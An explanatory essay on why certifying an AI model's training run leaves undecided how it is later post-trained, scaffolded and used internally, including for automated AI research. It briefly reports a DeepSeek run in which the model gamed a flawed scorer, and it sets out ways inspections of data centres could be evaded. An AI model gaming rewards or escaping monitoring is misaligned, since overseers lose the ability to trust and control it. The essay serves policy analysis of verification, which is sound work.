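# Changes in the Use of AI Models After Their Training Runs Have Been Inspected

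## What does inspecting a training run leave undecided?

Inspecting training runs is one proposed way to check that companies or rival states keep their agreements about artificial intelligence. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for any input. Such a run takes so much hardware and electricity that outsiders may be able to notice it, which is why many plans for verifying AI agreements start with training runs. A certified model is one whose training run inspectors have accepted as commercial. The certificate covers how the weights were produced but doesn't limit what the owner does with them afterwards. Weights are a file, which the owner can copy, train further, connect to tools or use to help develop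 a better model.

OpenAI's use of Codex is an ordinary example. OpenAI sells access to Codex, a line of models for writing software, and in 2026 it disclosed that its research team had also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes this statement as an example of what developers already make public about their own use of models. Suppose inspectors had certified the earlier Codex as a commercial product. Their finding would have been correct and would have remained so, since customers could still buy access to the model, but it would not have covered OpenAI's use of the model to build its successor.

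Debugging is a modest part of the work of building a model. The worry is where the arrangement leads as models take on more of that work, up to automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the research and engineering of improving AI.

### From training to use

Base training comes first and is normally the largest stage. The developer splits its data into tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks.

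Post-training is any later training that changes the weights. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples (well-handled customer complaints, say), and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights according to how the attempts score. The developer has to run the model to produce these recorded attempts, called rollouts. A cluster of chips doing reinforcement learning therefore spends part of its time on the same sort of computation as a cluster serving the public, which makes the two harder to tell apart from outside. A developer can also return to post-training at any time. The value of a certificate depends heavily on how much another round can change the model from what the inspectors saw, and on how much that round would cost.

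By themselves, a model's weights only turn an input into an output. The rest of a working product is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and copies of itself to work with. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts the prompts and the retrieval databases (stores of documents that the software searches to supply the model with information) as part of the "AI system" along with the weights, because such settings strongly influence what the system can do. The same weights can be a customer-service assistant when given a company's refund policy and instructions to be courteous, or at least a candidate for an automated researcher when given a code repository, permission to start experiments on a few hundred chips and a thousand copies running in parallel. Both uses are inference, which means running a trained model to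 produce output.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, though writers on the subject disagree about how much the term covers. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". They were concerned that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. Charnock and colleagues also include models that outsiders can use. They count any model that a developer deploys for privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. They argue that outside access makes no difference for most concerns, because the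 public has the same interest in how much autonomy the model has inside the company and what controls surround it. They would reserve a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that only the developer can access. Such models raise additional problems because outsiders find it especially hard to judge how capable they are and therefore what a thief could do with them.

Customers can use any certified model on the market, so the exclusive definition would never count a developer's own use of one as internal deployment, and it would leave out the Codex case. From here on, internal deployment therefore means a developer's use of its own model, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The privileged tasks are the part of that use most relevant to an agreement about AI development.

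An inspection of the training run ends, at the latest, with the last training that the inspectors examined. It does not cover later post-training, the scaffold or any inference. Internal deployment can also begin before a model is finished. Charnock and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic, its Mythos model was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. Citing Kwon and Casper (2026), *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, they add that internal systems can keep changing through additional training, integration and redeployment in a way that public products generally do not. Kwon and Casper studied how American and European rules handled internal deployment in 2025. They found that the rules concentrate on systems for outside users, and they list reliance on checks at a single point in time as one of the gaps.

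### Why rival states might want inspections

Inspection might reassure a regulator or a competitor when companies are involved, but the stakes are higher between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) ties inspection between states to the threat of sabotage. A state that built superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system and would endanger them just as much if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. Spies can find out what to target, and insiders and hackers can corrupt weights or training data so that the finished model performs poorly. Rivals could also escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants or, as a last resort, to missiles, against which above-ground data centres currently have no defence.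 Each side knows this and holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they insist that they are describing a dynamic, not recommending attacks.

A state that makes such threats has to know which data centres to target. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat itself gives states leverage to demand transparency from one another, including inspections, so that no government has to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to attack. This would lower the risk that an attacker disables data centres that only run AI services for consumers. Their example is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

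Human inspectors in a data centre may learn trade secrets or classified material and inadvertently disclose them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors instead, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. The AI would analyse code and commands on site, then issue a short verdict that might reveal only whether the facility "is creating new destabilizing models".

The verdict from inspecting a training run covers only how a model is made. A facility that trains no models and only runs one completed last year would pass, whatever the model was doing. But the sites that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to protect are consumer services, which are defined by how their models are used, and passing the inspection does not establish that a site serves consumers.

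The development that *Superintelligence Strategy* presents as the greatest danger, an "intelligence recursion", depends largely on how models are used. The term means fully autonomous AI research and development, whereas today's is AI-assisted. In the paper's example, a developer has one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and copies it 10,000 times. Copying a model and running the copies is inference, so a recursion could begin without a new training run.

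This probably does not defeat the proposal. The copies are there to design the next generation of models, which must eventually be trained, and an on-site inspector might catch that training. An AI inspector that reads code and commands could presumably answer a wider question as well, if both states agreed to it. But an inspector limited to the narrow question may raise the alarm late. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of AI development into a year. At that rate, six months of research before the next large training run would equal five years at the ordinary pace. The copies could also run in one facility while the training that uses their results takes place in another, and inspections of the research site would then never raise an alarm.

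Commentary on the proposal has mostly kept the emphasis on building AI systems. *Refining MAIM*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the target of deterrence as progress by projects whose creations could upset the balance of power. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises a more general doubt, that the proposal understates the problem of seeing into a rival's projects.

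### What inspectors would look for

A few months earlier, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) had looked more closely at the practical side of inspection in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They consider how to detect unauthorised training, such as a run that exceeds an agreed amount of computation or lacks a licence, and unauthorised data centres, such as one whose total computing capacity is above an agreed limit. They assume an adversary who is actively hiding the violation, and they review ten detection methods. Some need no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite and infrared images, power consumption, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers. Others need its permission, because inspectors have to enter data centres, chip factories or the offices of AI developers. Tracking a chip's location, or having the chip report forbidden use, requires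 agreement on how manufacturers build the hardware.

Wasil and colleagues imagine inspectors visiting a data centre, where they would match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, compare the site's total computing power with the limit, examine the records of large training runs and look for signs of tampering. They would also read any activity logs the chips keep. An operator could try to defeat the inspection by hiding hardware or doctoring the logs.

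The activity logs could in principle cover use as well as training. They are supposed to show that chips run only licensed code and serve their declared purposes, so if "customer service" were a declared purpose, a good enough log might expose a departure from it. But Wasil and colleagues also expect states to restrict access to protect privacy and trade secrets. Inspectors might then see enough to establish that no unauthorised training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what tasks the chips perform. That tradeoff is sensible if training is the main concern, but it withholds the information needed to tell whether the chips are being used for customer service or for research. Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of unauthorised deployment and inference to future work, though the uses they suggest states might wish to prohibit include AI research that could trigger uncontrolled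 AI development.

Later proposals cover the deployment of models as well as their development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) does so at the scale of thousands of chips working for several months. For declared uses of computing, inspectors confirm that trained models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims. They must separately establish that there are no undeclared uses, either in data centres they know about or in hidden ones. A declared facility is a data centre that its owner has reported and opened to inspection, while undeclared compute is AI chips, or time on them, that the owner conceals from inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic, judging that serious effort could make rules on both development and deployment in data centres verifiable within a few years. Both papers present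 plans for systems that mostly do not exist yet. Even if such verification proves feasible, an agreement may not need to go that far.

### An illustrative facility

A hypothetical example illustrates how much an inspection of training leaves out. A facility has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and the computing in a training run is usually measured in FLOP. The facility's owner trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for a given token; many models leave most of their weights unused at each step.

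A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 × parameters × tokens. The six has a simple origin. In predicting a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. For the invented model that gives

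6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Together, the chips could perform at most 10^20 FLOP per second. They never reach that rate, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, the facility delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and the run takes 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days. At 30%, it would take about 58 days.

These numbers are large but plausible. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems as of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, so the invented run is about fifteen times bigger. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, data centres drawing more than a gigawatt could contain over a million chips, and the invented facility has about a tenth of that number.

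Suppose the inspection goes perfectly. The owner declares the facility, and the inspectors count the chips and check the training records. They also carry out a recomputation, rerunning a sample of the recorded work on machines they trust to check that the results agree with what the operator declared. Everything matches, and on day 43 they certify the model as commercial. On day 44 the facility still has the 100,000 chips and the model's weights. The inspection covered only the training run, which used about 104 million of the 876 million chip-hours the facility has in a year, or 12%.

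For the remaining 88% they might ask for a compute allocation report, a statement of how the company divided its chip-hours among kinds of work. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing and its allocation to training or inference among the things that outsiders can verify today or in the near future. If the owner did no further training, the report would show 12% training and 88% inference. Those figures would be accurate whether the model spent the rest of the year answering customers or thousands of copies of it spent that time on AI research.

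*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper on how rival states could monitor each other's data centres, rejects reliance on such totals for much the same reason. Neither the FLOP used to train a model nor the ratio of training to inference gives much information about whether an operator follows rules on which models may run and for what purposes. The paper treats the covert running of approved models for forbidden uses as the hardest violation to guard against. It argues that a monitoring system good enough to detect this could also detect unapproved models and secret training runs. Nobody has shown that the reverse holds, and the invented facility suggests that it does not, since its inspectors could rule out a secret training run without knowing what the certified model did on day 44.

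## How far can post-training change a certified model, and at what cost?

On day 44 the owner of the invented facility can start training the certified model again. How badly this undermines the certificate depends on what another round of training adds and how long it takes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published figures for both. It trained one base model into both V3, a general assistant, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that V3 scored 39.2% on a 2024 invitational mathematics exam for American students, while R1 scored 79.8%. Because the two models started from the same weights, the gap comes entirely from later training. Making R1 took about a twentieth of the chip time that DeepSeek had spent on V3.

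### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning works like base training, except that the text consists of prompts with good answers and there is far less of it. The compute required is still 6 × parameters × tokens. The developers in *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 6.33 billion tokens. Training the much larger invented model on that much text would take the whole facility about eight minutes. Good answers are harder to obtain than the compute. People often have to write them, and DeepSeek found that human answers tend to leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs in its training examples to reason well.

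Reinforcement learning can do without written answers. It needs tasks, a way to score attempts at them, and a great many attempts. In DeepSeek's version, the model produces a group of answers to the same question and a program scores each one, for instance by running the code or checking the final number. The training software then compares each score with the rest of the group to get that answer's advantage:

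advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the model can move in one step. An answer's advantage is its score minus the mean score for that question, divided by the standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question in one of its runs. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method depends on a model that already succeeds occasionally.

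Most of the training time is spent on the model's attempts at tasks. *MemComposer* (2026) describes training small models to assemble memories for an AI agent (a model whose scaffold lets it act over many steps with little supervision). Generating attempts and simulating the agent's surroundings took 69–91% of each training step. The runs were tiny, at roughly 7 to 82 chip-hours, not counting computation by models the researchers used through outside services.

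Distillation is fine-tuning on another model's output. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, four from the Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on 800,000 examples it had assembled while making R1. The compute-intensive search for good reasoning had already happened during R1's training, so the smaller models only had to imitate the results. An inspector who had certified the original Llama training run would not have seen the data that gave the distilled version its added reasoning ability.

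### What a higher score means

A higher score after post-training can have several causes. The training may have drawn out an ability that the base model already had but seldom showed. It may have specialised the model, improving one kind of work while leaving others unchanged or slightly worse. Or it may have added an ability, so that the model now succeeds at tasks the base model would have failed however many times it tried. The difference matters for a certificate because inspectors who tested the base model hard enough could have found an ability it already had, but not one that the owner added later.

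Much of R1's performance can be explained by training that drew out abilities its base model already had. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News that if the right answer is already among a model's fifteen most probable answers, training can move it to the top. DeepSeek similarly explained that the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already generate plausible answers, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

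Experiments on small models give a rough measure of how far post-training can change a model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, to post-train a small base model and raise its score on one benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the average score was 7.5% before post-training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it to 23.2%. But the same base models reached 18.1% without post-training when the researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt. On six of the seven benchmarks, the models trained by Opus 4.6 scored lower than the prompted base models or beat them by no more than three points.

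The exception was function calling, which means writing a correctly formed request to a piece of software. The base models scored only 1.7% when given solved examples, but 75.9% after Opus 4.6 trained them. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained one of Google's small Gemma models to 89% on this benchmark, while Google's own post-trained version scores 67%. Official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours, far more than the agent used. But as Rank and colleagues point out, Google was trying to make a model that was good at many things, and the agent had to improve only one.

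Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has specialised a much larger model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about a trillion parameters. Cursor first continued the base training on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0% to 61.3%, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2% and GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. Composer 2 has an advantage on that benchmark because Cursor drew the tasks from its own engineers' sessions and trained the model in the same software. Results on public benchmarks are more mixed. The score rose from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests fixing software faults, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0%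 that Kimi's developers report for the original.

Whether post-training also adds abilities is still in dispute. One test gives a model K attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If reinforcement learning only makes known solutions more likely, the average score should rise while this best-of-K score stays flat. Cursor found that both rose throughout training and concluded that the model could reach more correct solutions than before. But Cursor was describing its own product, and the original model might have found the same solutions with a larger K. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that scaling up reinforcement learning can let a model do some tasks it could not have done before, however much computing it used to answer. Post-training probably does add some abilities, at least in the larger runs.

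OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, suggest a limit to how much post-training can increase a model's dangerous capabilities. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises called capture-the-flag challenges. It remained weaker than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the larger model did not reach that level even with the company's "field-leading training stack".

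OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the models. But it also had better training tools than almost any attacker would have, which makes the failure more convincing. How capable a model can become through post-training probably depends largely on the starting model. That is less reassuring when the starting model is already at the frontier, as a certified commercial model might be. Also, neither of OpenAI's tests involved AI research.

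### The case for "cheap"

The belief that post-training takes little compute comes in large part from a December 2023 study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared techniques that improve different benchmarks. Because ten extra points on a mathematics test may not be the same amount of progress as ten on a general knowledge test, they converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it.

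The compute-equivalent gain expresses the benefit of a post-training technique as a multiple of training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain benchmark score with the technique, and an ordinary training run would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improved model performs on that benchmark like one trained with five times the compute.

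Davidson and colleagues' survey of post-training techniques includes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On factual and mathematical questions it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. Fine-tuning therefore improved its performance on these questions more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, while using only about 0.1% of the compute of the original training. Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. A few techniques, such as better prompts, needed no training and left the model's weights unchanged.

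This is a problem for any agreement that limits the size of training runs. Suppose the limit were 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The invented model, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be within it. But a compute-equivalent gain of 5 from post-training would make it perform like a model trained with 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the agreement would forbid.

A gain of 5 matches the effect of five times the training compute only on the benchmark in question. Davidson and colleagues stress that it need not make a model as useful overall as the extra compute would, because more base training tends to help with everything. They worked from other people's published results and ran no experiments, so they put little weight on any single estimate. Some of their largest gains are no longer available to the owner of a finished product. Training models to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on tests of that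 skill, but the comparison was with models that had never had such training. A certified commercial model would already have had it.

### What the later figures changed

R1 is the best-documented case from the period after that study. DeepSeek reports using 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips: 101,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. V3 took 2,788,000 H800 hours and cost $5,576,000, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from DeepSeek's earlier report. R1 therefore took 5.3% as much chip time as V3, several times the 1% that Davidson and colleagues thought typical.

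That still took little compute, but Cursor's reports suggest that large gains can take much more. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, on the same base, and says post-training used more compute than the base model's own training. Two versions later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute went to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is the training of Kimi K2.5, the later work took nearly six times as much compute as the original run. That work covers more than reinforcement learning, since Cursor's method includes continued base training. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, which started from the same weights.

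It is hard to know how typical this is. Cursor began with someone else's model, so it had every reason to put its own compute into later training. The largest American developers build their own base models and may divide their compute quite differently. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts of the chip and AI industries, think that major gains are now coming from more reinforcement learning and that the big developers are concentrating on it. They do not establish what share of compute it takes, and Epoch AI says there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI judges that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 yet got a better model for coding and search, so a growing role for post-training need not mean more compute overall.

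The final run is also only part of the expense. DeepSeek's total leaves out its preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of the compute developers use for research goes to other work. Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year. Bad scoring can waste a run. DeepSeek describes one in which the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, because the model had learned to get high scores from a flawed scorer.

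Training a model for AI research poses a particular difficulty because the task may itself involve training another model. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) explains that attempts vary widely in length and that the agent gets little feedback before the end. An agent that struggles to load its training data may end up ignoring the data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) addresses the problem with a way to produce large numbers of post-training tasks, so that a model can learn to do post-training from records of agents doing those tasks.

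The expense would probably deter a frontier developer from changing its certified model less than the totals suggest, because the developer already has the staff, the environments and the records of past experiments. The same can't be assumed of a newcomer, which may have none of these.

 For such a company, the added cost of another round may be close to the cost of the final run alone.

The labour is also getting cheaper. In one of the PostTrainBench runs, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a Gemma model's score on a set of short programming problems from 0% to 37.3%. Its first attempt at training ran out of time on 203,178 examples, so it cut the set to 20,000, repaired a fault in the evaluation and trained again on 30,000. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in agent fees, plus at most about $30 for the chip. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 such runs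 and found that agents now carry out the whole process reliably and improve on the base model on every benchmark. Execution is not their main limitation.

Scores have risen since Rank and colleagues published theirs. *ANDES* (2026), which gives agents a tool for generating training data, reports an average of 33.4% across the same four base models. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the agent, raised one of them to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's official version. All four base models are very small by commercial standards, and agents may find a frontier model much harder to improve.

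### Ten hours on the invented facility

The base run in the invented facility used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the site delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% of its maximum. A post-training run of 1% of the original compute therefore takes

(1.5 × 10^24) / (4 × 10^19) = 37,500 seconds,

or a little over 10 hours. A run of 5% takes about two days.

Reinforcement learning would probably be slower, because chips generating attempts do less arithmetic per second than chips doing ordinary training. In its cost estimates Epoch AI assumes 15–35% of the maximum for base training and fine-tuning, but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning. The times then lengthen considerably:

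| Post-training compute, as a share of the base run | At 40% of maximum | At 20% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 hours | 21 hours | 3.5 days |
| 5% | 2.2 days | 4.3 days | 17 days |
| 100% | 43 days | 87 days | 347 days |

DeepSeek's chip-hour count for R1 is a check on these figures because it includes any time the chips spent waiting. R1's training used 5.3% as many chip-hours as the base run. At the same ratio, the invented site would need about 2.3 days.

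An inspector who returned once a year could easily miss a job of that length. But a run on the scale of Composer 2.5, at nearly six times the base compute, would occupy the whole site for about eight months even at 40%, and inspectors looking for large training runs would have a good chance of noticing it. The easiest changes to miss are therefore those that draw out or specialise what the certified model can already do. If the model is already a strong programmer, such changes may be enough to make it a more useful research assistant.

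The owner could use part of a site, or several sites. On a tenth of the chips, the 1% run would take a little over four days at 40%, leaving the other 90,000 to serve customers. Cursor spread the training of Composer 2 across three regions and generated the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each step it sent out only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

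Post-training may continue while a model is in use. Cursor also trains Composer on customers' interactions with it and releases an improved version several times a day. A certificate for one exact set of weights could go out of date within hours, while the product kept the same name and customers.

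## How can unchanged weights become a research system?

Suppose the owner of the invented facility never trains the certified model again. An inspector who returns six months later will find that the weights still match the certified file. But the owner could have rewritten the scaffold in that time, changing what the model is used to do.

### The loop

A scaffold is software that runs a model in a loop. It sends the model text containing instructions, a list of available tools and the record of the work so far. The model produces more text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a command to run a program. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model's output marks the job as finished or the software stops it. The weights don't change, so the model can use information from earlier steps only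 if it is in the record.

Suppose the owner wants a training program to run 10% faster. The model outputs a request for the code, and the scaffold returns it. The model then rewrites one function and outputs a request for a test on eight chips. Twenty minutes later the scaffold returns an error message, the model corrects its mistake, and the next test shows a 3% gain. Reaching 10% might take another forty rounds, each using ordinary inference like the earlier ones.

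The records get long. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, built a benchmark from recorded programming jobs. According to NVIDIA, its requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the scaffold also has to manage memory. It can drop the oldest material, replace it with a summary (compaction), or let the model keep notes in files and reopen them later.

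One copy of a model can also divide a job among other copies, called sub-agents, each with its own record. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long jobs with many rounds now dominate commercial inference traffic. Its hardware test includes sub-agents and contexts of a million tokens.

The instructions, tools and notes are stored outside the weights, in ordinary files that are usually on other machines. Permission to read the code for the next model, or to start jobs on a cluster, is an entry in an access-control system, and the number of copies is a setting in the software that assigns work to chips. Inspectors could not learn about any of these from even a perfect copy of the model. Changing them takes engineers' time but very little computation, so inspectors have no equivalent of the ten-hour training run to detect.

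### One model, two scores

How much the scaffold matters depends on the task, and the clearest recent measurement comes from puzzle games. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses (the scaffolds used for testing). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

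The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons before each answer:

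| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than it did at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, and it cost less to run. On the games both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

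OpenAI had already worked out why with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

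Inspectors who test a certified model in their own simple software could therefore badly underrate it. But the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is a poor guide to what an owner could gain by secretly improving a scaffold. Much of the gap arises because a deliberately plain harness lowers the model's score. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so its customers already have them.

The comparison is even weaker evidence of research ability. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A researcher has to decide which question is worth an experiment, perhaps wait days for the result, and then judge whether a small improvement is noise. Better memory would help with a long project, but the scores don't show whether Astra has that kind of judgement.

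Another ARC Prize test comes a little closer to research. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and model the guards' patrols, and one more to check its predictions against what happened. Building a model, testing its predictions and revising it is part of research, though researchers can rarely test a prediction as quickly and easily as by making one move in a game.

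### Longer reasoning and more attempts

An owner can also use more computation on each task, getting better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. This is called inference scaling. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared base training to an employee's education and inference scaling to giving that employee 1,000 minutes for a report instead of ten, leaving time to draft, criticise and rewrite.

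The benefit of repeated attempts is easy to calculate in an idealised case. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If its attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. In practice they are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a person or program still has to recognise the right answer among the 50. Repeated sampling therefore suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. A computer can also check some AI research, such as whether new code runs faster, but not the choice of what to study.

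Ord described the consequences for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and revised the argument later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Many rules identify powerful models by the computation used to train them, such as the EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Inference scaling makes training compute a less reliable proxy for what a model can do. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference might match one trained with 10^27.

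By that estimate, using ten times the usual inference compute would make the invented model perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of that range is above the hypothetical limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Ord acknowledges limits to this. Performance often plateaus after inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold, and improving it further takes substantial research. Models with more training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems are still likely to be those with the most training. In an earlier version, Ord wrote that inference scaling would derail rules based on training compute, but in the revision he says that it complicates them and that regulators need not abandon them. The revised view seems better, because a threshold can still identify the models that deserve attention, even though inspectors can't use it to determine how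 capable a particular model will be with a large inference budget.

Ord is concerned about internal use partly because a developer can run a model slowly and at great cost, distil its answers into a faster version, and then repeat the process with that version. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. At each stage the program searched thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move, and the next version learned to predict those choices. The final version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and the lower rating is still professional level. Ord thinks the method may not work for language models, and in October 2025 he noted that no developer had visibly succeeded with it.

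If it did work, the company would use most of its computation for internal inference, between comparatively short periods of training. The EU's threshold would count that inference as training compute, but Ord points out that the threshold only requires oversight once the model goes on the EU market. A company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Inference is also easier than base training to spread over several sites, so watching the largest data centres would reveal less.

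### Who can afford it

Heavy inference is expensive every time a model is used. Training costs more at the start, but a developer can spread that cost over all its customers. In the interview, Ord imagines an AI system that could have done human-level work for $1 an hour if its abilities had come from more base training. If they came from 10,000 times more inference instead, an hour would cost $10,000 and few people would use it, though he did not expect the price to stay at that level.

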